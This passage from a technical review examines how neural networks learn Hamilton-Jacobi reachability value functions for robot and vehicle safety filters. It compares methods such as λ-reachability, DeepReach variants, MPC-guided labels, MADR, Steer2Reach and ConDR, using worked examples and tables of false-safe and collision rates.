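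Small errors also accumulate. If a network misses its target by up to ε at every state, its error relative to the discounted solution can reach ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 per step can therefore grow to 1 at γ = 0.99 and to 10 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, an optimistic error of 0.01 per step raises the value on the doomed chain from −1 to zero after 100 steps. Li and colleagues report that their type of training often reaches a suboptimal solution even though the critic's loss is almost zero. A small mismatch between neighbouring states is therefore as weak a guide to the accuracy of V as a small residual is in equation-based training.

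For problems with a goal, Li and colleagues avoid annealing by putting the discount elsewhere. Let r(x) be positive inside the goal. Their recursion is

V(x) = max over u of min over d of min( ℓ(x), max( r(x), γ V(x⁺) ) )

Multiplying a number by γ doesn't change its sign, so V is positive exactly where the system can reach the goal safely, whatever γ is. A small enough γ also bounds the slope of V. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable system that, much like the leaning pole, drifts away from zero by 1% per step. Its value jumps at the boundary without discounting but is continuous for any γ below 0.990.

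Discounting also makes V tiny at states far from the goal, so a small network error can flip its sign. At γ = 0.95, a state 100 steps away has at most 0.6% of the largest goal value. Li and colleagues found that a small γ made the learned set too conservative and a large one destabilised training, and chose 0.95 for both of their problems. When they ran the learned controller under random disturbances from states in the learned set, it succeeded from 88.9% of them in a 12-variable drone race and 99.2% in a 10-variable highway problem. The remaining 11.1% and 0.8% were false positives for this controller, although a better one might have succeeded from some of those states.

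This solution doesn't work when the task is only to avoid failure indefinitely. Choi and colleagues pointed out that, without a goal to reach, the shrinking factor makes V zero throughout the safe set.

### Errors at ties and in noise

Bootstrapping can increase the error where a network rounds off a valley. Suppose each update in the dodge example covers 0.02 seconds and then blurs the result over σ = 0.1 metres. After many updates, the valley floor is about 0.25 metres too high, compared with 0.08 metres after a single blur. Halving the time step doubles the 0.25-metre error. This model somewhat overstates the error, because further blurring has less effect on a valley the network has already rounded. But the network's training targets come from its own earlier output, so spectral bias can remove detail from the training data as well as from the fit.

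Taking the maximum over actions adds another optimistic error at the same place. If the estimates for left and right each have an independent error of typically 0.1 metres, the larger estimate is on average 0.056 metres too high when the true values are equal. This bias disappears where one direction is clearly better. An adversary that picks the lower estimate when the true values are equal causes the opposite error. To limit overestimation, Kim and Kim train two value networks and use the smaller estimate at the next state.

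Random noise biases the target even if every stored value is correct. Suppose V is the expected worst margin, the present margin is 1, and the worst future margin is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The worst margin overall is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, so V should be 0. The recursion averages the future margins first and gets 1, so its target is min(1, 1) = 1.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) derive this inequality in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* for a different problem, where a low value means that a robot can regain its balance. The bias makes their monitor cautious, but in a safety problem it makes the filter optimistic. The bias doesn't arise if the recursion uses the worst disturbance instead of averaging over disturbances.

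### One bad moment in a long trajectory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards add up, so every step can provide information about the total. The worst margin of a trajectory, however, usually comes from a single moment. If a robot falls after 100 steps, the information about the fall is in the last transition, and one-step updates carry it back only one step at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Their method, λ-reachability, chooses a random number of steps n for each update. The target is the worst margin over the next n recorded states. With probability 0.99ⁿ, it also includes the network's estimate at the state after them. λ sets the average n, which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99, 20 for 0.95 and 2 for 0.5.

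For λ = 0, averaging over the random draws gives the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.99. Applying that recursion once reduces the largest error by 1%, while applying the λ = 0.99 version once roughly halves it.

The robots walked on flat ground, walked on rough ground or avoided moving obstacles, while random events pushed them towards failure. Each network trained for 2,000 steps. The false-safe rate in the table is the share of unsafe states misclassified as safe. The last column shows the result of applying each method's recursion to the doomed chain without the experiments' cap on n.

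| Method | Flat | Rough | Obstacles | Chain looks safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted baseline | 49.31% | 59.68% | 60.47% | 69 steps |
| λ = 0 | 47.42% | 60.17% | 59.63% | 69 steps |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.91% | 45.45% | 48.02% | 70 steps |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.38% | 9.23% | 9.15% | 90 steps |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.21% | 6.49% | 6.12% | 167 steps |
| Trained on observed outcomes | 0.09% | 2.71% | 2.05% | never |

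The chain column helps separate two explanations for the baseline's failure, the discount's bias and the slow spread of warnings. Going from the baseline to λ = 0.95 moves the point where the chain looks safe by only 21 steps, yet the false-safe rate on flat ground falls from 49.31% to 0.38%. The discount's bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The slow spread of warnings, which Chen and colleagues blame, fits these numbers better.

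The false-safe rates were higher on a real G1. When people pushed the robot, the rate was 45.21% for the baseline, 20.31% for λ = 0.99 and 19.92% for the network trained directly on outcomes observed in simulation. When they threw balls at it, the rates were 72.20%, 30.54% and 23.21%. Since even the directly trained network missed about a fifth of unsafe states, much of the remaining error probably comes from the difference between simulation and reality.

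These numbers cover only part of the kink problem. Because the walking controller was fixed, the learner never had to choose between two equally good manoeuvres, so its V had no valleys from such ties. The labels also rest on the assumption that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would have stayed safe.

Feng and colleagues combine bootstrapped targets with outcomes from complete simulated trajectories. They tested the combination on a noisy point mass with four state variables, where they could estimate the true value of a state from 1,000 simulations. With bootstrapping alone, 11.5% of the states that the network classified as recoverable were not. Adding the trajectory outcomes reduced this to 5.8%.

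The networks trained by bootstrapping alone overestimated safety, although the noise bias should have made them underestimate it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overly favourable extrapolation to states missing from the training data. On a simulated G1 with 69 state variables, 4.3% of the states that the combined method classified as recoverable on held-out trajectories were not, and 5.6% were not after strong pushes.

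### When the adversary learns too

When no grid solution is available, researchers often judge a critic by running its own controller. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues did this for reach-avoid problems and counted a *false success* when the network predicted success but the run failed. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for a simple car tested at two turning limits, and 20% for a six-variable lunar lander. In all three cases, false successes were more common than false failures, even though the exact discounted solution would have had no false successes.

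In the fourth problem, one car tried to reach a target while a second car, the defender, tried to catch it. The false-success rate was 23.3% against the learned defender. But this test doesn't measure how well the defender plays, and if it plays badly, the first car can win from positions where a better defender would have stopped it.

They therefore also searched for better defences against the attacker's learned policy. The search divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and tried all 59,049 ways of assigning one of three steering commands to each interval. It found a successful defence in 33% of the sampled positions where the attacker had beaten the learned defender. The corresponding error in a safety filter is a disturbance network that misses the worst disturbance and so makes unsafe states look safe.

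The two players also change each other's training data. For example, suppose a vehicle can try to pass an opponent on either side, but the opponent can always block whichever side the vehicle chooses, so the true outcome is failure. If the adversary network has learned to block the left, the actor learns to go right and the critic begins to predict success. The adversary then learns to block the right, and the actor switches back. The critic's predicted value rises and falls with each switch, and its final sign depends on when training stops.

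This can happen particularly if the adversary sees the state but not the control, as in the networks of Li and colleagues. Such an adversary learns a response only to the control the actor currently chooses, so the disturbance stays the same when the actor considers a different one.

### An actor with two good answers

A smooth actor fails where two different actions are equally good, even if the critic is exact. In the dodge example, the best command jumps between left and right at the centre line, but a network that outputs one continuous command has to pass through every value in between, including straight ahead.

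Suppose the actor changes gradually from full left to full right over the 10 centimetres on either side of the centre line. It never turns on the centre line and turns only slightly near it, so a vehicle that starts 1 centimetre left of centre moves away slowly at first. The vehicle needs 1.13 seconds to clear a barrier with a half-width of 1 metre, whereas an immediate full turn needs 0.99 seconds. If a filter with an exact V waits until 0.99 seconds remain and then uses this actor, the vehicle hits the barrier 14 centimetres inside its edge.

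The critic's learned values depend on its training target. If the target uses the best available action, V stays correct, but it indicates that escape is possible in states where the actor fails to escape. If the target uses the actor's own action, V drops near the centre line. The filter then intervenes early enough for its own actor, but it also rejects some states that a better controller could keep safe.

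Some methods train an actor that outputs a bell-shaped distribution of commands instead of a single command. When two commands are equally good, the mean of the distribution can still lie between them, in which case a filter that applies the mean steers the car straight ahead. Q-learning with a short list of actions avoids this problem because it picks one action from the list. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues used this method for their cars. The argument about actors follows from continuity, and none of these experiments measured how often this problem causes a crash.

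Kim and Kim make the filter less dependent on the slope of the value network. They train one network for V and another for how fast V changes under each control, and a smooth filter uses both. The second network doesn't have to reproduce the rounded slope of the first, but its targets are still differences between estimated values, divided by the time step. With steps of 0.005 seconds, an error of 0.001 in such a difference becomes an error of 0.2 in the rate.

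The second network models the rate of change of V as a linear function of the control, which is wrong where V has a valley. On the centre line, where the vehicle can dodge to either side, turning either way preserves V while driving straight lowers it, and no linear function can have this shape. If the network's output there is the average of the two sides, it predicts the same rate for every command. Training pushes the best available rate towards zero, so the predicted rate for driving straight is also close to zero, and the filter allows the vehicle to continue straight until V reaches zero.

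Kim and Kim counted how often their filter found no acceptable control. This never happened in a million calls on each of three systems, and it happened in 0.23% of calls on a one-legged hopping robot. But their design almost guarantees that the network will rate some control as acceptable, so the low count doesn't show that the network is right at a kink.

Their comparison with an exact solution uses a cart confined between −1.4 and 1.4 metres. The learned values and rates look close to the exact ones for time steps from 0.1 down to 0.005 seconds, including where the rates jump. The comparison is visual and gives no false-safe rate. The problem has a peak but no valley, so it doesn't test the case in which the linear form fails. In their other experiments, the filter reduced failures while a separate learner practised balancing and hopping, and the learner earned higher rewards, but these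 results don't show where the boundary lies.

### Accurate values without a boundary

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) replaces the minimum over time with a sum of costs. The system incurs a negative cost while it is inside a target set and zero cost elsewhere, so the lowest possible total is negative if it can reach the target and zero if it can't. Standard discounted learning applies because the costs add up, and discounting doesn't change the sign of the total. Treating the target as the failure set and maximising the total instead of minimising it gives the corresponding safety problem.

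A small sine network trained on a cart with two state variables had a mean absolute error of 0.0215 and a maximum error of 0.1006, measured against a numerical solution of the same discounted equation on a 201 × 201 grid.

We can infer little about a safety boundary from these errors. The exact value is zero at every state from which the target is unreachable, so no sign change marks the edge of that region. Solanki and colleagues couldn't extract the edge directly from their own grid solution, so they overlaid the contour from a conventional one. A network with a typical error of 0.02 would scatter small positive and negative values across the zero-valued region.

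The comparison with the network has no boundary between safe and unsafe states. It uses an infinite horizon, and a cart on an open track can eventually reach the target from any position and speed. The exact value is therefore negative everywhere, so the test measures how well the network fits a surface but can't show whether it separates safe states from unsafe ones.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, point out that reinforcement learning trains the value function only along sampled trajectories, so the function may not satisfy the underlying differential equation. Training on the equation alone can settle on an almost trivial solution. They therefore train an actor and critic first, to bring the value function close to a meaningful solution, and then add the equation's residual and boundary conditions to the loss.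 In their one-variable example, this method recovered the correct value function, while a method based on the residual alone failed. Their problem has random noise in every direction, and they smooth the edge of the target, so the value function they train on has no kinks.

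## Repairing equation-based training with structure, better samples and one-sided losses

A network trained on the residual can round off kinks in V, and it can also converge to a function with kinks that V doesn't have. Several groups have tried to fix these errors while keeping the residual loss. Some build known facts about V into the network's formula, some add approximate values or choose the training states more carefully, and one changes the loss to penalize errors in the dangerous direction more heavily.

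### Starting from the margin function

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, changed DeepReach so that its network N learns only a correction to ℓ:

V(x, τ) = ℓ(x) + τ N(x, τ)

When no time remains, the second term is zero, so V equals ℓ whatever the network outputs. The training loss therefore needs no term for terminal error and no weight to balance that term against the equation error.

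The formula also copies every corner of ℓ into V exactly. In the dodge with final margin |y| − r, the true V is |y| + τ − r, so N only has to output 1. If the final margin is instead the smooth function (y² − r²)/(2r), N has to equal (|y| + τ/2)/r, which contains the valley. The network therefore still has to learn any kink that comes from a choice between manoeuvres and is not already in ℓ.

A copied corner can also be in the wrong place. In the 8-metre corridor, ℓ peaks at x = 4, but for a cart moving right at 2 m/s, V peaks at x = 3. The correction has to cancel the peak at x = 4 and create one at x = 3, and a smooth network does both imperfectly.

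Singh and colleagues compared methods by the share of the state space that they could verify as safe (or, for tasks with a target, as successful) at a 99.99% level. Their method raised this share from DeepReach's 41.4% to 61.1% for a bicycle-like robot among five obstacles, from 62.3% to 68.6% for three aircraft, and from 0.4% to 33.4% for a rocket landing. A version that learns a correction but omits the factor τ, and so doesn't fix the terminal values, did worse than DeepReach on three of the four problems. The exact terminal condition therefore seems to matter more than learning a correction.

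For the bicycle robot, the two methods had similar unsafe sets before verification, covering 95% and 92% of a coarse grid solution's volume. Most of the gain came from a smaller safety correction afterwards. Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between obstacles make accurate values hard to learn in this case.

V can never exceed ℓ, and a network can be built to obey that bound too. *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) passes the network's output through *softplus*, the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, and subtracts the result from ℓ. The robots compute ℓ from sensor readings, so the predicted safe set can never overlap an obstacle the robot has observed. The paper trains on grid solutions instead of the residual, but the formula works with either. However, the formula doesn't identify doomed states outside the failure set. For the car 30 metres from the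 wall at 20 m/s, ℓ is 30, so the formula allows any value below 30.

### Networks that take a minimum or a maximum

A network can form a sharp kink if its last step takes the maximum or minimum of several smooth functions. Darbon and Meng (2020), in *On some neural network architectures that can represent viscosity solutions*, proved that certain networks of this type solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with no error, kinks included. One of their designs has the form

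min over i of ( J(x − τvᵢ) + τbᵢ )

where J is the cost at the final time, and vᵢ and bᵢ are adjustable numbers. Each branch gives the cost of travelling in one fixed direction. For a controller that maximises, the minimum becomes a maximum. The dodge needs only two branches:

V = max( J(y + τ), J(y − τ) )

Here J is the final margin, and the two branches are its values after a full dodge to the left and after a full dodge to the right. Even if J is smooth, the maximum of the two branches has the valley in exactly the right place.

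An engineer using such a network has to know what kind of kink to expect, because a maximum of smooth functions forms only valley-shaped kinks and a minimum forms only peak-shaped ones, while a general safety problem can need both. The engineer also has to know which manoeuvres can be best. For example, if the vehicle had to return to the centre line and its final score were −|y|, the same two branches would give −τ on the centre line, but the correct value is zero because the vehicle can stay where it is. The min-of-charts network of Jimenez and colleagues could rely on such knowledge because every route in the pursuit game is known in advance.

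Darbon and Meng's proof also requires a convex Hamiltonian that depends only on the gradient of V. Even the cart in the corridor doesn't meet this requirement, because its Hamiltonian contains the velocity. The theorem identifies the equation that a network with given parameters solves, but it doesn't provide a way to find the parameters for a particular vehicle.

Smoothing the minimum or maximum would make training easier, but it can change which equation the network solves. *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for some Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equations* (2019) shows that, for one choice of parameters, a smoothed network of a related type exactly solves the equation with an added smoothing term.

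### Labels from simulated manoeuvres

An engineer who doesn't know the shape of V can still estimate its value at individual states. *Model predictive control*, or MPC, simulates many possible control sequences and picks the best. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* describes how to turn this into training data for DeepReach:

1. Draw a random state and a random time remaining.
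2. Draw 100 control sequences at random around a nominal sequence, keeping the nominal one among them.
3. Simulate each sequence in steps of 0.02 seconds and record the smallest margin along the way.
4. Make the best sequence the new nominal one, and run steps 2 and 3 again, for ten rounds in total.
5. Store the best sequence's smallest margin as the label for the starting state. Label the later states on the same trajectory with the smallest margin from there onwards.

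These labels help against false solutions, which can only lie above V. Some manoeuvre achieves each label, so if no disturbance acts, a label can exceed V only through simulation error. On the centre line half a second before the barrier, the false dodge solution W gives +0.5. No simulated manoeuvre from there can do better than −0.5, so even one label would expose an error of a metre.

The procedure also handles ties between sequences, because it keeps the single best one instead of averaging them. Averaging a left dodge and a right dodge would produce a path into the barrier.

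Random search gets worse as the sequences get longer, which makes the labels too low. MPC-guided DeepReach therefore recomputes the labels each time the curriculum has extended the horizon by 0.2 seconds, simulating only the new stretch and using the learned V for the rest. On a drone problem, leaving out this step raised the mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.23. However, a learned V that is too high can make the recomputed labels too high.

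The network first fits the labels, then fits the labels and the equation together as the horizon grows, and finally trains further to reduce false-safe errors. The loss in this last stage multiplies the error by 100V wherever the network predicts a positive V but the label is negative.

The table compares this method with training on the equation alone (using the exact terminal condition) and training on the labels alone. It gives the share of the state space that each method could verify as safe at a 99.9% level. The last problem, publisher-subscriber, is a benchmark with a freely adjustable number of variables.

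| Problem | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone (2 variables and a motor setting) | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Race car (7) | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber (40) | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% |

The vertical drone flies between a floor and a ceiling, like the cart in its corridor but turned upright, with gravity. The exact safe set fills 26.2% of the state space. Training on the equation alone failed even in this low-dimensional problem, with a mean squared error of 7.81, or a typical error of about 2.8 in a corridor 3 metres high. Training on about ten million labels reduced the mean squared error to 0.41 but left the values noisy. The combined method reached 0.009 with labels from only 300 starting states.

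On the race car, equation-only training left V almost equal to ℓ. The combined method also failed with labels from 150,000 starting states, but it recovered 76.3% with 300,000. The quadrotor has almost twice as many variables, but needed only 5,000 starting states to reach 89.8%. Even with labels, removing the curriculum reduced the verified share to zero for both systems.

In a test of the race car's filter, 30 runs began inside the verified safe set. The unfiltered controller crashed in all of them, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it never crashed in 25 seconds and covered 187 metres on average.

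### Labels when an adversary acts

When there is a disturbance, a simulated manoeuvre no longer shows what the controller can guarantee, because the simulated disturbance may not be the worst one. Searching over the moves of both the controller and the disturbance at once is difficult, so *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) searches over the moves of one while the other follows the gradient of the current V.

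This produces two sets of labels. For the first, the program searches for the best control against the learned disturbance. If the search is perfect, the label can't be below the true V, because the learned disturbance may be weaker than the worst one but can't be stronger. For the second, the program searches for the worst disturbance against the learned controller, and a perfect search gives a label no higher than V. Training on both sets pulls the network towards values between them.

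The gap between the two sets should be widest at kinks. V has a peak where the adversary has two equally good options. A network that rounds off this peak has almost no slope there, so the learned adversary has no clear direction to move in and the control-side labels come out too high. Ties between the controller's options cause the opposite error in the other set. Teoh and colleagues don't measure these effects.

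MADR was tested on a chase between two ground robots, with six state variables in total, for which a grid solution was available. The exact unsafe set filled 7.51% of the region examined. MADR's unsafe set filled 7.82%, DeepReach's filled 4.60%, and the one from ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method with a trained adversary, filled 0.37%. DeepReach therefore missed at least 39% of the exact unsafe set, and ISAACS missed at least 95%. Their reported overlaps with the exact solution, 0.969 for DeepReach and 0.928 for ISAACS, look much better because they match the overlaps of the large safe sets, not the small unsafe ones.

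Teoh and colleagues also tested the controllers as evaders against an exact pursuer, starting from 100 states just inside the true safe set. The pursuer caught the exact evader 10 times, MADR's 17 times, ISAACS's 60 times and DeepReach's 71 times. The exact evader should never lose from a safe state, so errors from the grid and time steps probably explain some of these captures. MADR's advantage as an evader was smaller in 500-second runs on real robots. The exact pursuer needed 31 seconds on average to catch the exact evader, 15 to catch MADR's and 11 to catch DeepReach's.

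For a 13-variable quadrotor in wind, MADR's safe rate was 98.9% over 100,000 trajectories, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. MADR took 4.2 hours to train, while DeepReach took 1.7. Teoh and colleagues leave convergence, error bounds and formal safety guarantees to future work.

### Choosing where to check the equation

DeepReach checks its equation at states drawn uniformly from the whole state space, most of which no sensible trajectory visits. Steer2Reach, the method Park and Tu (2026) present in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, draws states from simulated trajectories. It starts 512 trajectories at random states, moves them in 50 steps using the control and disturbance derived from the current V, and adds a little noise. Training then checks the equation at 4,096 of the visited states and repeats the process with the updated V. Steer2Reach needs neither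 MPC labels nor a curriculum.

The dodge may explain why this should help against false solutions, although Park and Tu don't examine the question. A controller that follows W steers nearby vehicles towards the false peak on the centre line and keeps them there. On a road 6 metres wide with a one-second horizon, about one in eight visited states would lie within 2 centimetres of that peak, compared with one in 150 uniformly drawn states. Narrowing the false crease would then reduce the loss much less. At a true valley, however, the dodges lead away from it, so few points would land there except at the start of a trajectory.

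Park and Tu compared their method with uniform sampling, MPC-guided DeepReach, and a standard scheme that samples more points where the residual is large. The table gives the share of starting states from which each learned controller stayed safe, averaged over three training runs.

| Problem | Uniform | Large-residual | MPC-guided | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone (2) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
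| Pursuit (3) | 91.8% | 92.3% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Race car (7) | 66.8% | 40.2% | 82.1% | 71.9% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 87.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| Publisher-subscriber (40) | 38.8% | 23.2% | 39.7% | 39.9% |

These numbers measure the controller's performance, not the accuracy of the boundary. On the 40-variable problem, uniform sampling kept almost as many states safe as the better methods, but none of the states it classified as safe were among them. Steer2Reach was also more accurate than MPC-guided DeepReach wherever true values were available, with a relative error of 0.10 compared with 0.57 on the 40-variable problem. The comparison with uniform sampling is cleaner because it used the same network as Steer2Reach, while MPC-guided DeepReach kept its own default design.

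Sampling where the residual is large did worse than uniform sampling on the three largest problems. Kinks may be part of the reason, because a smooth network can have a large residual at a true valley even when it is as accurate as a smooth function can be. The scheme then keeps sampling points where more training can't remove the error.

Steer2Reach's main weakness shows up on the race car. At high speed, the car's equations contain terms that depend on 1/v and 1/v², which make the simulated trajectories numerically unstable. The trajectories drift away from the real dynamics, and the training points drift with them. Park and Tu tried pushing the points back into the allowed region or discarding them, but both fixes biased the sample and neither restored performance.

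Park and Tu also tested building V ≤ ℓ into the formula. For the quadrotor, this raised the steered controller's safe share from 92.3% to between 93.8% and 94.3%, depending on the function used. On the vertical drone with uniform sampling, one function raised the safe share from 46% to 56%, while softplus lowered it to 26%. The bound is correct in every case, so the drop must come from how the formula affects training.

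*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) aims to sample training points on the boundary of the safe set. *Pontryagin's maximum principle* gives conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy, using an extra vector that plays the role of the gradient of V. Trajectories on the boundary graze the failure set without entering it. The method searches for these grazing points, follows the trajectories backwards from them, and uses the states along the way as training points.

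The car can graze the wall only if it arrives with zero speed. Tracing full braking backwards in time from that point gives a gap of v²/10 at speed v, which is exactly the boundary of the safe set. At 20 m/s, the gap is 40 metres.

Tracing the boundary backwards from grazing trajectories is harder when there are two ways round an obstacle, because the boundary can then have a kink. Trajectories that graze a round obstacle on the left and on the right, followed backwards, meet at the tip of the unsafe region. They supply points on both sides of the tip, where samples are most needed. Beyond the tip, they continue into the safe region, where they still satisfy Pontryagin's conditions but no longer trace the boundary, since those conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The theory also assumes that the margin has a continuous gradient near the grazing point, which excludes corners of the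 failure set.

Dallas and colleagues tested the method on a racing car, drawing 60% of the training states near the boundary. The baseline drew the same share uniformly near the edges of the track. After 30,000 rounds of training, a two-layer network had a failure rate of 30%, compared with 66% for the baseline. For a three-layer network, the rates were 45% and 50%. The gap narrowed with longer training, so the method mainly reduces computation.

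The new method also produced safe sets closer to the reference, with an overlap of 0.70 instead of 0.40 for the two-layer network. But the reference was a larger DeepReach network, because Dallas and colleagues had no exact solution. If that network rounded the same kinks, a safe set with this error would score as correct. On a real car, the filter kept a human driver within the road edges of a test course and took about 3 milliseconds per decision.

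### A loss that prefers values that are too low

None of these samplers changes how the residual loss treats the direction of an error. The loss penalises a residual that pushes V up as much as one that pushes it down, although only the first makes unsafe states look safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, proposed a loss that treats the two directions differently. It relies on *subsolutions*, functions that satisfy two inequalities instead of the full equation:

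- ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V) ≤ 0
- V ≤ ℓ

By the *comparison principle*, a smooth function that starts at or below ℓ and satisfies both everywhere can't exceed the true value function, so it never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

ConDR (short for Conservative DeepReach) enforces the second inequality through the formula V = ℓ − τ softplus(N). At τ = 0 this gives V = ℓ, and afterwards V always lies below ℓ. Training has to take care of the first inequality. Let R = ∂V/∂τ − H be the quantity that should not be positive. Because a trained network always misses its target slightly, ConDR aims for R = −ε instead of zero, where ε is a small safety margin. The loss adds up three terms, each averaged over the sampled points:

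- max(0, R + ε), with weight 1, penalises points where R is above −ε.
- min(|R + ε|, ℓ − V), with weight 1.2, requires R to be close to −ε or V to be close to ℓ.
- max(0, −R − ε), with weight 0.15, mildly penalises points where R is far below −ε.

With the first term alone, a network could satisfy the loss by making V very low everywhere, which would classify every state as unsafe. The second term prevents this, because V would then be far below ℓ and R far from −ε.

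Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution V_ε of the shifted problem satisfies

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The right-hand inequality holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original equation. The left-hand one holds because V − ετ, where V is the true value function, has the same gradient as V and a rate of change in τ that is lower by ε. It is therefore a subsolution of the shifted problem and can't exceed V_ε. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, the target is never more than 0.02 too low.

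The theorem covers this ideal target but not the trained network, which has a valley of low values that the target lacks. The following argument isn't in the paper. Take the dodge with the smooth final margin (y² − r²)/(2r), and let U be any smooth function with ∂U/∂τ ≤ |∂U/∂y| everywhere. If U is roughly right at the sides of the road, its lowest point at each τ lies between them. The slope in y is zero there, so U can't be rising with τ, and its lowest value never exceeds the initial −r/2. The true V is positive across the whole road once τ exceeds r, but a smooth U still classifies some position as unsafe, however far away the barrier is.

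A network can either make this strip of false alarms very thin or violate the inequality near the valley and lose the guarantee there. It doesn't have to choose when the valley comes from a corner in ℓ, because ConDR's formula reproduces that corner.

The one-sided loss can also fail to penalise false solutions. Subtracting ετ from the false dodge solution W makes R exactly −ε at almost every point, so all three loss terms are zero there. With ε = 0.02, the modified solution is still +0.49 on the centre line half a second before the barrier, where V is −0.5.

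### What ConDR achieved

Givens and colleagues tested four systems with a horizon of 1. Air3D is a game between two aircraft, described by their relative position and heading, and Air6D is the same game with separate coordinates for each aircraft. The other two systems have no adversary. One is a nine-variable system of three vehicles that cooperate to avoid each other, and the other is a 13-variable quadrotor that avoids a cylinder. Givens and colleagues used ε = 0.085 for the quadrotor and 0.02 for the rest. They also combined ConDR's loss with MADR's labels.

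A grid solution was available for the two aircraft games. The table gives the share of truly unsafe states that each network classified as safe.

| System | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR with MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 0.22% | 2.66% | 1.72% | 0.09% |
| Air6D | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.23% | 0.06% |

On Air3D, four of ConDR's five training runs had no false-safe states. Its average false-safe rate implies about 0.45% for the fifth, which is worse than DeepReach's average. ConDR had fewer false-safe errors than DeepReach but wrongly rejected more safe states, 0.71% compared with 0.59% on Air3D and 0.65% compared with 0.32% on Air6D.

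MADR did worse than DeepReach here, although it far outperformed DeepReach in its own paper. The two papers used different problems and training settings. Givens and colleagues generated labels from 500 states at each renewal and trained for 15,000 rounds on these games, while Teoh and colleagues used a dataset of 20,000 and trained for 150,000 rounds on their robot chase. The comparison with MADR is therefore weaker evidence for ConDR than the comparison with DeepReach.

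They then used each network in a least-restrictive filter, testing 400 starting states per training run. For the aircraft games, they could choose starting states known to be safe, and the adversary either always turned towards the other aircraft or followed a learned V. The table gives collision rates.

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR with MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, simple adversary | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
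| Air3D, safe starts, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, safe starts, simple adversary | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Air3D, unverified starts | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
| Air6D, unverified starts | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles, unverified starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
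| Quadrotor, unverified starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the lowest collision rate in every test. Its filter intervened about as often as DeepReach's, in 3.7% to 8.8% of time steps, except on the quadrotor, where it intervened in 1.4% of steps and DeepReach's in 0.6%.

The Air6D results show that an accurate boundary isn't enough to prevent collisions. ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of unsafe states, yet the learned adversary still caused a collision in 7.8% of runs from safe starts, compared with 0.4% in Air3D, which is the same underlying game. Since misclassification is so rare, the most likely causes are that the filter's override depends on the gradient of V and that the filter doesn't intervene until V has already reached zero.

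Removing parts of ConDR on Air3D shows which ones matter. The collision rates are for safe starts and the simple adversary.

| Version | False-safe | Safe states rejected | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.6% |
| DeepReach with V ≤ ℓ built in | 0.14% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| V ≤ ℓ and the first loss term only, ε = 0 | 0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| ConDR with ε = 0 | 0.21% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
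| ConDR without the second loss term | 0.06% | 3.92% | 0.0% |
| ConDR without the third loss term | 0.14% | 1.06% | 0.4% |
| ConDR without V ≤ ℓ built in | 1.07% | 0.68% | 9.0% |
| Full ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.0% |

Building in V ≤ ℓ removes more than half of DeepReach's collisions on its own, and ConDR without it does worse than DeepReach. The version that classifies every state as unsafe crashes about twice as often as an aircraft with no filter, because it overrides every action but its V gives no useful direction to steer.

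The margin ε also partly protects against errors in the model of the vehicle. Givens and colleagues prove that if R is at most −ε everywhere, V remains a subsolution for any true system whose Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε. In simulation, they made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until that fraction reached about ε, then rose. Increasing ε lowered accuracy roughly in proportion.

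For a trained network, the condition on R doesn't hold everywhere. ConDR violated one of the two inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and about half for MADR. Givens and colleagues used 200,000 samples to estimate a bound on the violation that covers 99% of states, and raised each filter's threshold to match. ConDR then had the smallest unsafe set on every system. On the quadrotor, its unsafe set covered 7.1% of the state space, compared with 12.4% for DeepReach. But the remaining 1% of states can include those around a kink.

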